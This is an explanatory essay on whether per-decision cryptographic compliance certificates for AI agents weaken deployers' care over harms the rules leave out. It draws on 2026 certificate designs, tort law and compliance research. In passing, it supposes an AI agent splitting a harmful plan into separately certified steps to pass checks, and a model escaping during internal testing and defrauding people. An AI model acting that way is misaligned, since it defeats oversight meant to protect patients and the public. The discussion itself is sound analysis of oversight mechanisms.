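# Do compliance certificates for AI decisions act as safe harbours that weaken care?

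## What a certificate for one AI decision proves and what it leaves out

A decision certificate is a checkable record that one decision or action of an AI system satisfied a stated set of rules. A hospital might want one for each prescription an AI agent writes, and a bank for each payment an agent sends. Computer scientists and companies published several designs in 2026. The designs use different cryptography but have much the same aim, which is to let someone who trusts neither the AI system nor the organisation running it confirm that the rules held in that one case.

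The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or carry out decisions about other people, and the vendor is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. Besides obeying the certified rules, a deployer can help prevent harm by testing and monitoring the system, having people review its output and acting on complaints. This effort is called *care*, and it costs money. Some people expect a deployer that holds a certificate for every decision to spend less on care over harms that the rules do not cover. Others expect protection for those who comply to increase care, and still others think the result depends on how the certificate affects the deployer's legal liability. Nobody appears to have run a field test on AI decision certificates, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from tort law, earlier legal protections and studies of certification and checklists.

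### From a rule to a certificate

Most of the designs follow the same steps. Someone writes a rule in a formal language, so that a computer can determine whether a case satisfies it. For each proposed action, the system gathers the facts that the rule needs, and a program checks them against the rule. If they satisfy it, the program issues either a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, or a mathematical proof. Outsiders can verify either one, and the result goes into a log. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes a common way to build the log. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint that ties it to the entry before, so a checker can detect whether anyone has later deleted, inserted, reordered or altered a record.

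Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, turns the rule into arithmetic. Each logical statement becomes a polynomial, an expression built from addition and multiplication, whose value is zero if the statement is true and positive if it is false. Equality becomes a squared difference:

[t = t′] = (t − t′)²

Suppose a rule requires a refill to repeat the dose on record, 20 mg. A refill of 20 mg gives (20 − 20)² = 0, so the rule holds. A refill of 40 mg gives (40 − 20)² = 400, so it fails. To require two things at once, Gabbay adds their polynomials. Squaring keeps the differences from cancelling when they are added. Suppose the rule also fixes the quantity at 30 tablets, and the agent orders 10 tablets of 40 mg. The plain differences, +20 and −20, would add up to zero and let the order through, but their squares add up to 800, so the order fails. To require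 at least one of two things, Gabbay multiplies their polynomials, since a product is zero if either factor is.

Once the whole rule is a single expression that must equal zero, the agent, or a program working alongside it, can use existing cryptographic methods to produce a short proof that some data make the expression zero. The recipient checks the proof without repeating the computation and, in some versions, without seeing private data such as a medical record. Gabbay's certificate has six parts: an identifier for the rule and for the version of the software that translated it, the proposed action, the public data needed for the check, an approved verification key, a fingerprint of the proof system's settings, and the proof itself. If the proof fails, the recipient rejects the action.

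A true statement can also fail the check. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table correctly records that 2² = 4, but the check rejects it because the entry refers to a supporting step, 2¹ = 2, that is missing from the table. So a deployer has to do the work of supplying evidence in the required form even when an action is right.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) models its design on how institutions work. Nobody supervises a physician's reasoning step by step, but a pharmacy will not dispense a restricted drug without the right papers. The AI agent likewise plans as it pleases but has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. It must first declare the action to a central program, the hub, which issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence it requires. The agent then visits independent sources. Each source checks one condition and signs its answer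 together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot forge an answer or reuse an old one. The hub verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, checks that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed policy to the facts. It refuses the action unless the policy permits it. The hub logs the decision with the supporting evidence, and a third party can rerun the whole check later.

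### The prescribing example

Salfeld-Nebgen works the design through for an AI clinical agent which has concluded that a patient needs a controlled substance, meaning a drug whose prescription the law restricts. Three sources supply signed facts: the patient's electronic health record, a drug-interaction service, and a service that confirms the licence from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The policy permits the prescription if

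- the drug-interaction check came back clear;
- the DEA licence is valid;
- the patient is at least 18;
- for a controlled substance, the DEA authorisation extends to that drug's legal class;
- for a patient transferring from elsewhere, the release of the earlier medical records has already gone through the same hub.

The certificate shows only that the action met these five rules, the *certified constraints*. None of them concerns the diagnosis or the dose. An agent can therefore get a certificate for prescribing an opioid for abdominal pain when the patient has appendicitis and needs a surgeon, or for ordering the standard dose for a patient whose kidneys can no longer clear the drug. *Uncovered harm* is harm of this kind, which can occur even when the action meets every certified constraint.

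A defective certificate is a different problem from a harm that the certificate does not cover, though the two are easily confused. The interaction service may hold bad data, or a thief may have stolen its signing key. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub confirms that the service signed the statement but does not guarantee that the statement is true. A licence may lapse between the check and the prescription, and an expiry time narrows that gap without closing it. The system may also do something other than what it declared. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) sets out formally that a valid proof about a request does not establish that the software went on to execute the same request. Engineers can work on all of these problems, with better key storage, shorter expiry times or trusted hardware. Better cryptography would not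 help in the appendicitis case, where every signature is genuine and every attested fact is true, but the patient is still in danger.

Both designers concede that a certificate does not show that the policy itself is right. Salfeld-Nebgen writes that "policy correctness is not assured by the model" and leaves the choice of the rule to the organisation. Gabbay's certificate "does not prove that the policy was wisely chosen", nor that the translation into polynomials is free of bugs, and Gabbay leaves those questions to governance and risk management. Salfeld-Nebgen also worries that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each receive a proper certificate, just as a physician can write a formally correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

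Deployers can, however, extend a certificate to cover harms it previously left out. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives the example of a clinical tool that breaks its recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support for them. One claim is that the patient's creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) of 22 mL per minute falls within the drug's permitted range, but the drug label that the tool retrieved contradicts this. Koomullil proposes a certificate that measures contradicting evidence as well as support, and blocks the output if the contradictions pass a threshold. A deployer who has thought about kidney function can therefore write a rule that brings this harm under the certificate. But someone has to think of the risk first, usually after a test, a complaint or a near miss, and the existing certificate does not record that exercise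 of care.

Koomullil ran a small test in a controlled file system, injecting unsafe actions for an AI agent to propose. The certificate check, using a first set of rules, blocked 67% of them, well short of the 95% target that Koomullil had registered beforehand. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%, and with no check every unsafe action got through. The certificate check did not block any of the harmless deletions and similar actions in the test. A third of the unsafe actions passed because the rules were incomplete, but anyone who read the log of these attacks could identify the missing clauses and add them. The 67% depends on which attacks the tester chose, so it can't be assumed to hold in a clinic, and the test did not measure any deployer's behaviour.

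Koomullil distinguishes *computational verification*, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs, from *semantic verification*, which would establish that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. Koomullil does not attempt semantic verification, and all the designs described above are computational. They also cover one decision at a time, so they cannot detect harms that show up only across many decisions.

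### What is in use and what is only proposed

Much of this has yet to be built. Gabbay is still working on a cryptographic implementation. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub is a proof of concept, public since May 2026. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández have a prototype that runs on a desktop computer and takes about 0.35 seconds to produce an 805-byte proof and 0.31 seconds to check it. Speed is therefore no great obstacle for a very simple rule like theirs, but proofs should take longer to produce as rules become more complex. No outside cryptographer has audited the circuit. The prototype also lacks the part of their model that would tie a proof to the circumstances of the request, such as the state of the system at the time.

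Other protocols from 2026 differ mainly in what they record. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) bundles a standardised description of the action with receipts from the running system, records of approval, material for replaying the check, and commitments that protect the bundle's integrity. Sahu's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that is not a standard. Two more drafts appeared in the same month, August 2026. Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) proposes a signed receipt that states who decided, which tool or resource was at stake, what the policy check returned and when. Chueayen's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) gives a good, short reason for wanting such receipts, which is that when someone questions an AI decision, the party under question often wrote the record.

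Commercial products provide part of what such a certificate requires. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that intercepts each request an AI agent makes to a tool, then allows or denies it based on policies in Cedar, the policy language Salfeld-Nebgen uses for the prescribing example. The announcement mentions no certificate that an outsider could check afterwards. ChainIT, a vendor of identity and payment software, proposes such a certificate. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed compliance decision for each transaction, but its status table lists that record as in development and the interface for using it in a final authorisation as only proposed. The paper leaves the allocation of legal liability to the law and to contracts.

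Card payments come closest to real use. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record developed with Google that links a cardholder's identity, their instructions to an AI agent, and the resulting purchase. By September 2026, Mastercard said its Agent Pay service used Verifiable Intent. The record shows only whether the purchase matched what the shopper authorised, so a defective heater bought according to instructions would pass. Shared standards are further behind. EMVCo, a technical standards body for card payments, was still developing a common way to register and retrieve a consumer's authorisation in October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards,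 wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent payments are live but that the parties hesitate whenever the stakes are high.

### What the law could attach to a certificate

None of these designs gives a deployer legal protection by itself. That protection has to come from a legislature, a regulator, a court or a contract, and its strength varies.

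Suppose the patient with failing kidneys sues the hospital. The usual claim would be *negligence*, meaning that the hospital failed to take the care a reasonable hospital would have taken, and that this failure caused the injury. A hospital with no special protection can still raise a *compliance defence*, the argument that meeting a regulation or standard defeats a claim for harm, but the court may reject it. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, compliance counts as reasonable care until the other side proves otherwise, so the patient can still win by showing that a reasonable hospital would have checked kidney function before settling the dose. A *safe harbour* is a stronger protection, a legal rule that shields anyone who meets listed conditions from liability or penalty. If the conditions are Salfeld-Nebgen's five and the protection covers every injury from the prescription, the patient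 loses even if the hospital obviously should have checked kidney function.

Utah already has a safe harbour close to this case. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The analogy with a decision certificate is only partial, because the protection depends on keeping to the contract rather than on a proof about each renewal. The state's promise also concerns its own enforcement, which is different from immunity against a patient's claim for damages.

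The pilot has other patient safeguards besides the safe harbour. It excludes high-risk medicines, and the system checks for contraindications and passes uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that physicians also review the output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 9% disagreement rate is limited evidence, because a physician's disagreement doesn't show that a renewal would have caused harm, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. It does suggest that some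 renewals call for judgement beyond the system's built-in checks, and a deployer who stopped paying for physician review would lose that judgement.

A certificate might change how much care a deployer takes over harms the certificate doesn't cover, through three channels. In the *liability channel*, care falls because the certificate lowers what the deployer expects to pay for those harms. For example, the hospital drops its pharmacist's dose review once a lawsuit over kidney harm can no longer succeed. In the *effort channel*, work on the certified constraints either displaces care over uncovered harms or helps it. The pharmacist may lose the hour for dose reviews to maintaining the link to the drug-interaction service, or that link may also bring the kidney results onto the screen. In the *attention channel*, care falls because people who see a certificate believe the matter is settled,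 so the pharmacist sees that the prescription has passed and does not look at the dose. Only the liability channel requires the law to give the certificate any weight, so the other two could operate even in a hospital whose lawyers expected no protection from it.

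## The view that certificates weaken care

The case for expecting certified deployers to take less care rests on four claims:

- Deployers can earn a certificate only for what a program can check.
- Effort is limited, so work on the certified constraints leaves less for everything else.
- Legal protection, or a deployer's belief that it has protection, spreads beyond what the program checked.
- Deployers therefore put less effort into preventing uncovered harm.

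Few people would dispute that a program can certify only what it can check, which is why the prescribing policy has rules about age and licences but none about the diagnosis. The main dispute is over whether effort is limited, which would reduce care through the effort channel, and whether protection spreads, which would reduce it through the liability channel.

### Rewarding one task out of two

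*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing. The paper shows that the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

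The answer depends on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier for the teacher. The tasks are *substitutes* if more work on basic skills makes it harder to teach thinking skills as well, for instance because both have to fit into the same school day. Rewarding test scores then draws effort away from thinking skills, so the school should weaken the reward or drop it. The tasks are *complements* if work on one makes the other easier, as it might if students who read fluently learn to argue more easily. In that case the reward improves both kinds of teaching.

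A reward for one part of a job can end all effort on another. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder attends to detail, and that the builder minds only the total hours, not how they are divided, and enjoys the work enough to put in some hours without a bonus. For a flat fee, the builder will divide those hours however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder stops attending to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner does best to pay the flat fee.

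Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes mostly from the contracts that firms write. For example, managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no bonus tied to sales or profit, while franchisees keep at least 90% of sales. They argue that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on commission might not. These contracts fit the theory and show what employers guard against, but they don't show how much managers would neglect the restaurant if they were paid on commission.

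A deployer also differs from the builder because a court can examine a harm the certificate didn't cover after it has happened, while the homeowner can never measure attention to detail. As long as the patient with failing kidneys can sue, the hospital has a financial reason to check doses, even though no certificate covers them. Lawsuits measure care late and unreliably, but they do reward it. A law that shielded certified hospitals from every claim would put them in the builder's position, rewarded only for what someone can check in advance.

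### A small model of the deployer's choice

A simple version of the two-task problem shows how much depends on each assumption. Let *x* be the deployer's care over the certified constraints and *y* its care over uncovered harm. The cost of care is

x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy

and care reduces the deployer's expected liability by

ax + by

Here *a* is the saving from each unit of *x*, and *b* the saving from each unit of *y*. The squared terms make each further unit of care cost more than the last. The number *k*, between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of care interact. They are substitutes if *k* is positive, because each unit of *x* then raises the cost of the next unit of *y*, and complements if *k* is negative, because each unit of *x* then lowers that cost.

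The deployer adds each kind of care until one more unit would cost as much as it saves. At the margin, *y* costs y + kx and saves *b*, while *x* costs x + ky and saves *a*. Therefore

y = b − kx and x = a − ky

and substituting the expression for *x* into the one for *y* gives

y = (b − ka)/(1 − k²)

If the result is negative, the deployer takes no care at all over uncovered harm, since care can't fall below zero.

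A certificate can raise *a* because it makes care easier to prove. A hospital that checked every drug interaction might struggle to show this in court three years later, but with a certificate it can, so each unit of that care saves it more. Whether the certificate also changes *b* depends on the law. Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 1, the certificate raises *a* to 1.5, and a blanket shield, one that also protects the deployer against claims for uncovered harm, then cuts *b* to 0.5. Care over uncovered harm, *y*, changes as follows:

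| | No certificate (a = 1, b = 1) | Certificate (a = 1.5, b = 1) | Certificate and blanket shield (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| No interaction (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody appears to have measured *k* for any deployer. They do help separate two disputes that are easy to confuse, one over *k* and one over *b*. If the law leaves *b* unchanged, the certificate's effect on care over uncovered harm depends on the sign of *k*. The certificate halves that care when the two kinds of care compete and raises it when they help each other. If they don't interact, only *b* matters. A large enough cut in *b* lowers care whatever the sign of *k*, and in the table it more than cancels the gain when the two kinds of care help each other.

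Changes in *b* also affect *y* more than equal changes in *a*, because the effect of *a* is *k* times the size of the effect of *b*, and *k* is always smaller than 1 in absolute value. When *k* is 0.5, for example, cutting *b* reduces *y* twice as much as raising *a* by the same amount. The liability channel is therefore more worrying than the effort channel, at least if a certificate changes the two savings by similar amounts.

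The model also partly supports the case for certificates. When *k* is 0.5 and *a* rises to 1.5, care over the certified constraints doubles from 0.67 to 1.33, so total care rises even though care over uncovered harm halves. Patients as a group could be safer if the certified constraints cover the most common dangers, though the patient with failing kidneys would still be worse off.

The model probably exaggerates the effort channel in one respect. In it, the deployer keeps earning more by adding care over the certified constraints, but a certificate is normally pass or fail. Once the prescription has met all five rules, the hospital gains nothing by meeting them more thoroughly. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that likewise meets the visible requirement and stops there. If the rules fix *x*, then *y* is b − kx, and what matters is how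 much effort it takes to pass. Computers can produce simple proofs quickly, so most of that effort probably goes into connecting record systems and keeping the rules up to date. A hospital that buys a ready-made system for this may displace very little other care.

Deployers can also influence *k*. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, so that rewarding the measurable tasks does not draw the same person away from the others. A hospital could give the certification work to its software staff and leave dose review to its pharmacists. The two groups would still compete for money, but no pharmacist would have to choose between the two tasks during a shift. However, separating the jobs would not address the liability channel.

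### How protection could spread

The model takes *b* as given, and it isn't obvious why a certificate about five rules should reduce what a hospital expects to pay when it has broken none of them. A legislature could grant blanket protection from liability, but sociologists and lawyers who study compliance describe a slower process, in which organisations, and eventually courts, come to treat visible procedures as though they were the whole of a legal duty.

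The sociologist Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, asked why so much race and sex inequality persisted in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. The Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out what the law meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, an episode on Edelman's work. Personnel managers and company lawyers did most of this interpreting, and they saw the aim as avoiding lawsuits. They wrote policies, set up complaint procedures and appointed diversity officers. Some of these measures helped, but others were *symbolic compliance*, visible procedures that signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct it covers. An employer could have a policy it never enforced, a diversity officer with no power, or a review board that rejected every complaint.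 Judges increasingly accepted such procedures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law.

This theory can apply to decision certificates, even though their rules are exact and Edelman's process begins with a vague law. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, points out that Edelman was concerned with vague standards combined with procedural rules. The vague standard requires a company to achieve something without specifying how, and the procedure gives it an easy way to show that it has. A hospital with certificates would face the same combination. Its duty to take reasonable care is vague, its five rules are precise, and its lawyers would have good reason to present the five rules as the meaning of reasonable care in prescribing.

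The economic incentive is clearest in criminal law. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003), written soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, examines the many areas of American law that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, such a programme could cut a convicted company's fine by up to 60%. It usually includes a written code, training, monitoring, a channel for reporting violations and a senior person in charge. Krawiec argues that a company can easily imitate all of these, and that a court can seldom tell an imitation from a genuine programme after an offence. A company that profits from misconduct can then continue it and face a smaller penalty. Honest companies, meanwhile, have to pay for programmes they don't need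 because the law treats companies without one so harshly.

Companies seem to have responded to the offer of lighter sentences even though courts rarely granted them. Krawiec reports that between 1994 and 2001 only two organisations received a lighter sentence for an effective programme. Yet in a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. This gives some support to the claim that believing in protection can change behaviour even when there is little actual protection. It isn't conclusive, because a programme might also have helped a company avoid prosecution, since the Justice Department informally took such programmes into account.

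There is little evidence on whether the programmes prevented misconduct. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none showed a deterrent effect. In the most recent, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers compared companies' programmes with their record of workplace safety violations. They found no reduction in lawbreaking, and companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations. McKendall and colleagues suspected that managers were using the programmes as window-dressing. But a company with repeated violations has more reason to build a programme, so the correlation doesn't show that the programmes did harm.

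This research falls short of showing that certificates weaken care. A programme that deters nobody wastes money but leaves care unchanged. To show that care fell, a researcher would need to compare the same companies with and without the protection, which most of the studies Krawiec reviews do not do. Krawiec also does not treat the programmes as bad in themselves, and accepts that most managers are probably sincere about preventing violations.

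Waldman's research on privacy is closer to AI, since it concerns technology companies and the software they buy to document compliance. Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff over twenty months, and attended industry conferences and webinars. European data protection law requires companies to consider the risks to the people whose data they hold, but several lawyers and consultants told Waldman that company programmes tend to shift their focus to risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Waldman compares this to "teaching to the test", which the critics of test-based pay cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom feared. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

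The same research contains evidence that the two kinds of care can be complements. Waldman accepts that the threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue does much to make executives take privacy seriously and gives privacy staff a say in decisions they might otherwise have no part in. Those staff may then raise concerns that no rule requires them to raise. In the model's terms, a larger *a* would then increase *y*. Interviews can show that both effects occur, but not which is more common, and Waldman did not measure how companies treated personal data before and after adopting the paperwork.

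Waldman's most detailed example also shows a limit of the analogy with certificates. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Google to have an outside assessor report on its privacy programme. Waldman read a redacted version of the first report and found that its conclusions rested almost entirely on Google's own statements. For example, the assessor cited Google's answers to questions as evidence that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. A well-designed decision certificate would prevent this because its evidence comes from independent sources. Independent evidence also weakens Krawiec's worry about imitation, since it means that a hospital, for example, can't easily fake a certificate that a patient is over 18.

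It could still present a genuine certificate as evidence of good prescribing in general. The certificate's reliability might make this worse, because a judge who has learned to distrust corporate ethics codes may be more impressed by a mathematical proof and may not notice how little it proves. This is a guess about how courts will behave, and nobody can test it until such cases reach them.

### Lost customers and reputation

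One objection is that companies have more to fear than lawsuits. Hospitals lose business when they injure patients, and banks lose depositors when their AI agents send money to the wrong people. Some managers also care about doing the job well. Waldman recounts that many of the chief privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed described the law as a minimum and spoke of keeping the trust of customers and employees. But these officers were regarded as leaders in their field, so the typical company may be less conscientious.

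Even if the objection is correct, care can still fall in the model. Suppose the fear of losing customers adds 0.5 to *b* throughout the first row of the table, where the two kinds of care are substitutes. The deployer then takes more care over uncovered harm at every stage, but that care still falls after the certificate and the blanket shield, from 1.33 to 0.33 rather than from 0.67 to zero. Customers would prevent this drop only if they reacted more strongly to a harm when the deployer held a certificate. Some might, if they felt the certificate had misled them.

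Krawiec expects the opposite. In her account, a cosmetic programme makes a company look legitimate to customers and investors as well as to courts, so it reduces both market and legal penalties. She supports this with an argument about how companies use legitimacy, not with figures on lost sales. There is better evidence that consumers misread the symbols of compliance. Waldman cites research by Turow and colleagues in which more than half of the Americans surveyed believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their information with anyone. A privacy policy only states what the company does with the data, which may well include sharing it. Burnat and Davidson draw on a related result by Bénabou and Tirole that visible good behaviour can crowd out unseen effort when an audience judges a company only by what it can see.

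Customers who misread a certificate in this way would lower the reputational part of *b*, just as a blanket shield lowers the legal part. The size of this effect probably depends on how noticeable the harm is. Patients and journalists notice a death from a wrongly prescribed opioid, and a certificate is unlikely to reassure them. They are much less likely to notice a hospital's AI agent ordering slightly too high a dose for thousands of people with weak kidneys.

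Reputation is also a weak incentive for care when the people a deployer harms are not its customers. A landlord that screens tenants with AI, or a bank that uses it to reject loan applications, makes decisions about people who may never do business with it. Rejected applicants rarely learn how the system treated others, and the landlord's existing tenants have little reason to ask. A pattern of harm often comes to light only through a lawsuit, so a safe harbour that blocks the lawsuit may also protect the deployer's reputation.

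## The view that protected compliance raises care

Supporters of legal protection for those who comply think the threat of a lawsuit often fails to make deployers careful, contrary to what the case against certificates assumes. They argue that a duty as vague as "reasonable care" leads some firms to waste money on defensive measures and others to give up useful work, while firms that see no way of satisfying a jury stop trying. They would rather have experts set a clear and demanding target, and have the law protect anyone who meets it.

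### What a vague standard does to care

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Calfee and Craswell analysed how a profit-seeking firm behaves when it can't predict what standard a court will apply. Because of this uncertainty, a careless firm may escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each added precaution also lowers the chance that a court will find the firm at fault and make it pay for all the harm, which gives it a reason to take more care than it should.

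Suppose a hospital decides how much to spend each year on pharmacists who review doses. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. Spending 200 is best for the hospital and its patients together, because it gives the lowest total of spending and harm, 600. A clear standard requires that amount. Under a vague standard, the hospital knows only the chance that a court will call its spending too low, and courts are as likely to demand too much as too little. A hospital that falls short pays for all the harm to patients who sue. The last four columns give its expected cost (spending plus damages), with the cheapest choice in bold.

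| Spending | Harm | Chance a court finds it too low (vague standard) | Vague, all victims sue | Clear, all victims sue | Vague, a quarter sue | Clear, a quarter sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 95% | 855 | 900 | **214** | 225 |
| 100 | 600 | 80% | 580 | 700 | 220 | 250 |
| 200 | 400 | 50% | 400 | **200** | 250 | **200** |
| 300 | 320 | 20% | **364** | 300 | 316 | 300 |
| 400 | 290 | 5% | 415 | 400 | 404 | 400 |

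If every victim sues, the vague standard leads the hospital to spend 300, which is more than the extra safety is worth. If only a quarter sue, it does best to spend nothing. A clear standard leads the hospital to spend 200 in both cases, so it raises care when few victims sue.

Calfee and Craswell's general result explains why the vague standard can work either way. At the best level of care, a firm's expected gain from taking slightly more risk is

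(1 − F)L′ − F′L

Here *L* is the expected harm, *F* is the chance that a court holds the firm liable, and *L′* and *F′* are the rates at which these rise as the firm takes more risk. The first term is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for. The second is the harm it already causes, multiplied by the added chance of paying for it. The firm takes too little care if the total is positive and too much if it is negative. If courts award damages only for the harm that proper care would have prevented, the second term disappears, and uncertainty can then only reduce care.

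The gain from a clear standard also depends on how many victims sue. *Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury* (Abraham, Rabin and Weiler, 1993) cites a Harvard study of New York hospitals in which only one in 7.5 negligently injured patients filed a claim. At that rate, the hospital in the table would expect to pay 120 if it did nothing, so it would ignore even a clear duty that cost 200 to meet.

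The clear standard reduces care at the cautious hospital. Its spending falls from 300 to 200, and harm to patients rises from 320 to 400. This reduction is an improvement by Calfee and Craswell's measure, because the last 100 of spending prevented only 80 of harm. A clear standard set too low would do more damage. If the law required only 100, the hospital would spend 100, and harm would rise to 600.

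This model applies a single standard to all the hospital's care, but a certificate sets a clear standard for only part of it. If checking drug interactions becomes a clear duty while dose review stays under the vague standard, spending on dose review stays at 300 or at zero, leaving aside the two-task model's effects of one kind of care on the other. If the law also blocks claims over doses, that spending is zero in either case. The argument from clarity therefore supports expecting more care only over the certified constraints, and only from deployers that were neglecting them.

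Supporters also point to the cost of unpredictable verdicts. Abraham and colleagues report that juries award three times as much for medical malpractice as for motor accidents, even after adjusting for the victim's age and the severity of the injury. They argue that the prospect of a huge award can make firms and insurers so cautious that it costs far more than the same payments would if predictable. Doctors, for example, practise defensive medicine, ordering extra tests and treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that this cost about three times what doctors paid in malpractice premiums. But some of those tests prevent injuries, so a reform that ended defensive medicine would also end some useful care over uncovered harm.

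Other firms respond to liability by leaving the market. Ball (2025) recalls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in the 1980s vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and municipalities struggled to afford liability insurance, or to get it at all. Lawsuits were only partly to blame, since Abraham and colleagues attribute much of the short-run rise in premiums to cycles in the insurance industry. The evidence is also old. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* found that almost all plausible examples of litigation making medicines scarcer or more expensive came from before 1990, and could not determine whether the benefits of liability for medicines exceeded its costs. Even if protection from liability brings a product back to the market, that doesn't show that its maker takes more care over it.

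Firms value clarity for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. Their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that uncertainty hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue the worst offenders. However, they expect greater uncertainty to change a firm's effort only slightly, even though it may reduce the firm's expected profit by much more. A firm's eagerness for a safe harbour is therefore poor evidence that the safe harbour would change how careful it is.

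### Protection in exchange for a stricter standard

If firms will give something up for certainty, a legislature can ask them for more care than the law requires. Ball proposes such a bargain for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year against a "heightened standard of care". In return, certified developers would have a safe harbour from all tort claims (civil claims for harm) over other people's misuse of their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

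Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a telephone. Ball thinks statutes and regulation handle the harm from misuse of a general-purpose technology better than lawsuits do, because people can misuse it in so many ways. If this were left to lawsuits, judges and juries without expertise would write the first substantive standards, and what those standards covered would depend on the facts of whichever cases reached them.

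The safe harbour has several limits:

- It does not protect a developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- It leaves statutory liability intact, including liability under civil rights and consumer protection law.
- It does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model that escapes during internal testing and defrauds people.
- Legislators could restrict it to smaller harms, for example property damage below $500 million. Above that line, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection.

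Ball would also allow a rebuttable presumption in place of the safe harbour for all claims, but expects that some developers would then decline to join.

The bargain raises care only if developers accept it. Suppose the stricter standard costs $50 million a year to meet. A developer that expects to pay $80 million a year in misuse claims will join, but one that expects to pay $20 million will not, unless it values the certificate for other reasons. Ball thinks it might, because corporate customers would trust a certified developer more. Strong tort liability makes the bargain more attractive, so a legislature that weakened liability for everyone would have less to offer developers in return for care.

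Ball's proposal could lead developers to take more care over harms that nobody has thought of yet, because a certificate can require them to look for such harms. The safeguards Ball wants to encourage include monitoring for illicit requests, testing models against attacks and researching how to control models. Each of these can reveal a danger that no rule mentions, whereas the five checks on a prescription require nothing comparable.

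However, the safe harbour reduces the reward for care in matters the standard does not cover. Suppose a certified developer learns of a new way to misuse its model and responds too slowly. A court might call this negligent but not grossly negligent, and the safe harbour would then block the victims' claims. The developer would still have to worry about its reputation and the next audit, since the private body could withdraw its certificate. Ball also gives the commission power to revoke a negligent private body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer that body had certified. This gives developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to impose a penalty that also harms developers who did nothing wrong, and Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt penalty meant for serious misconduct.

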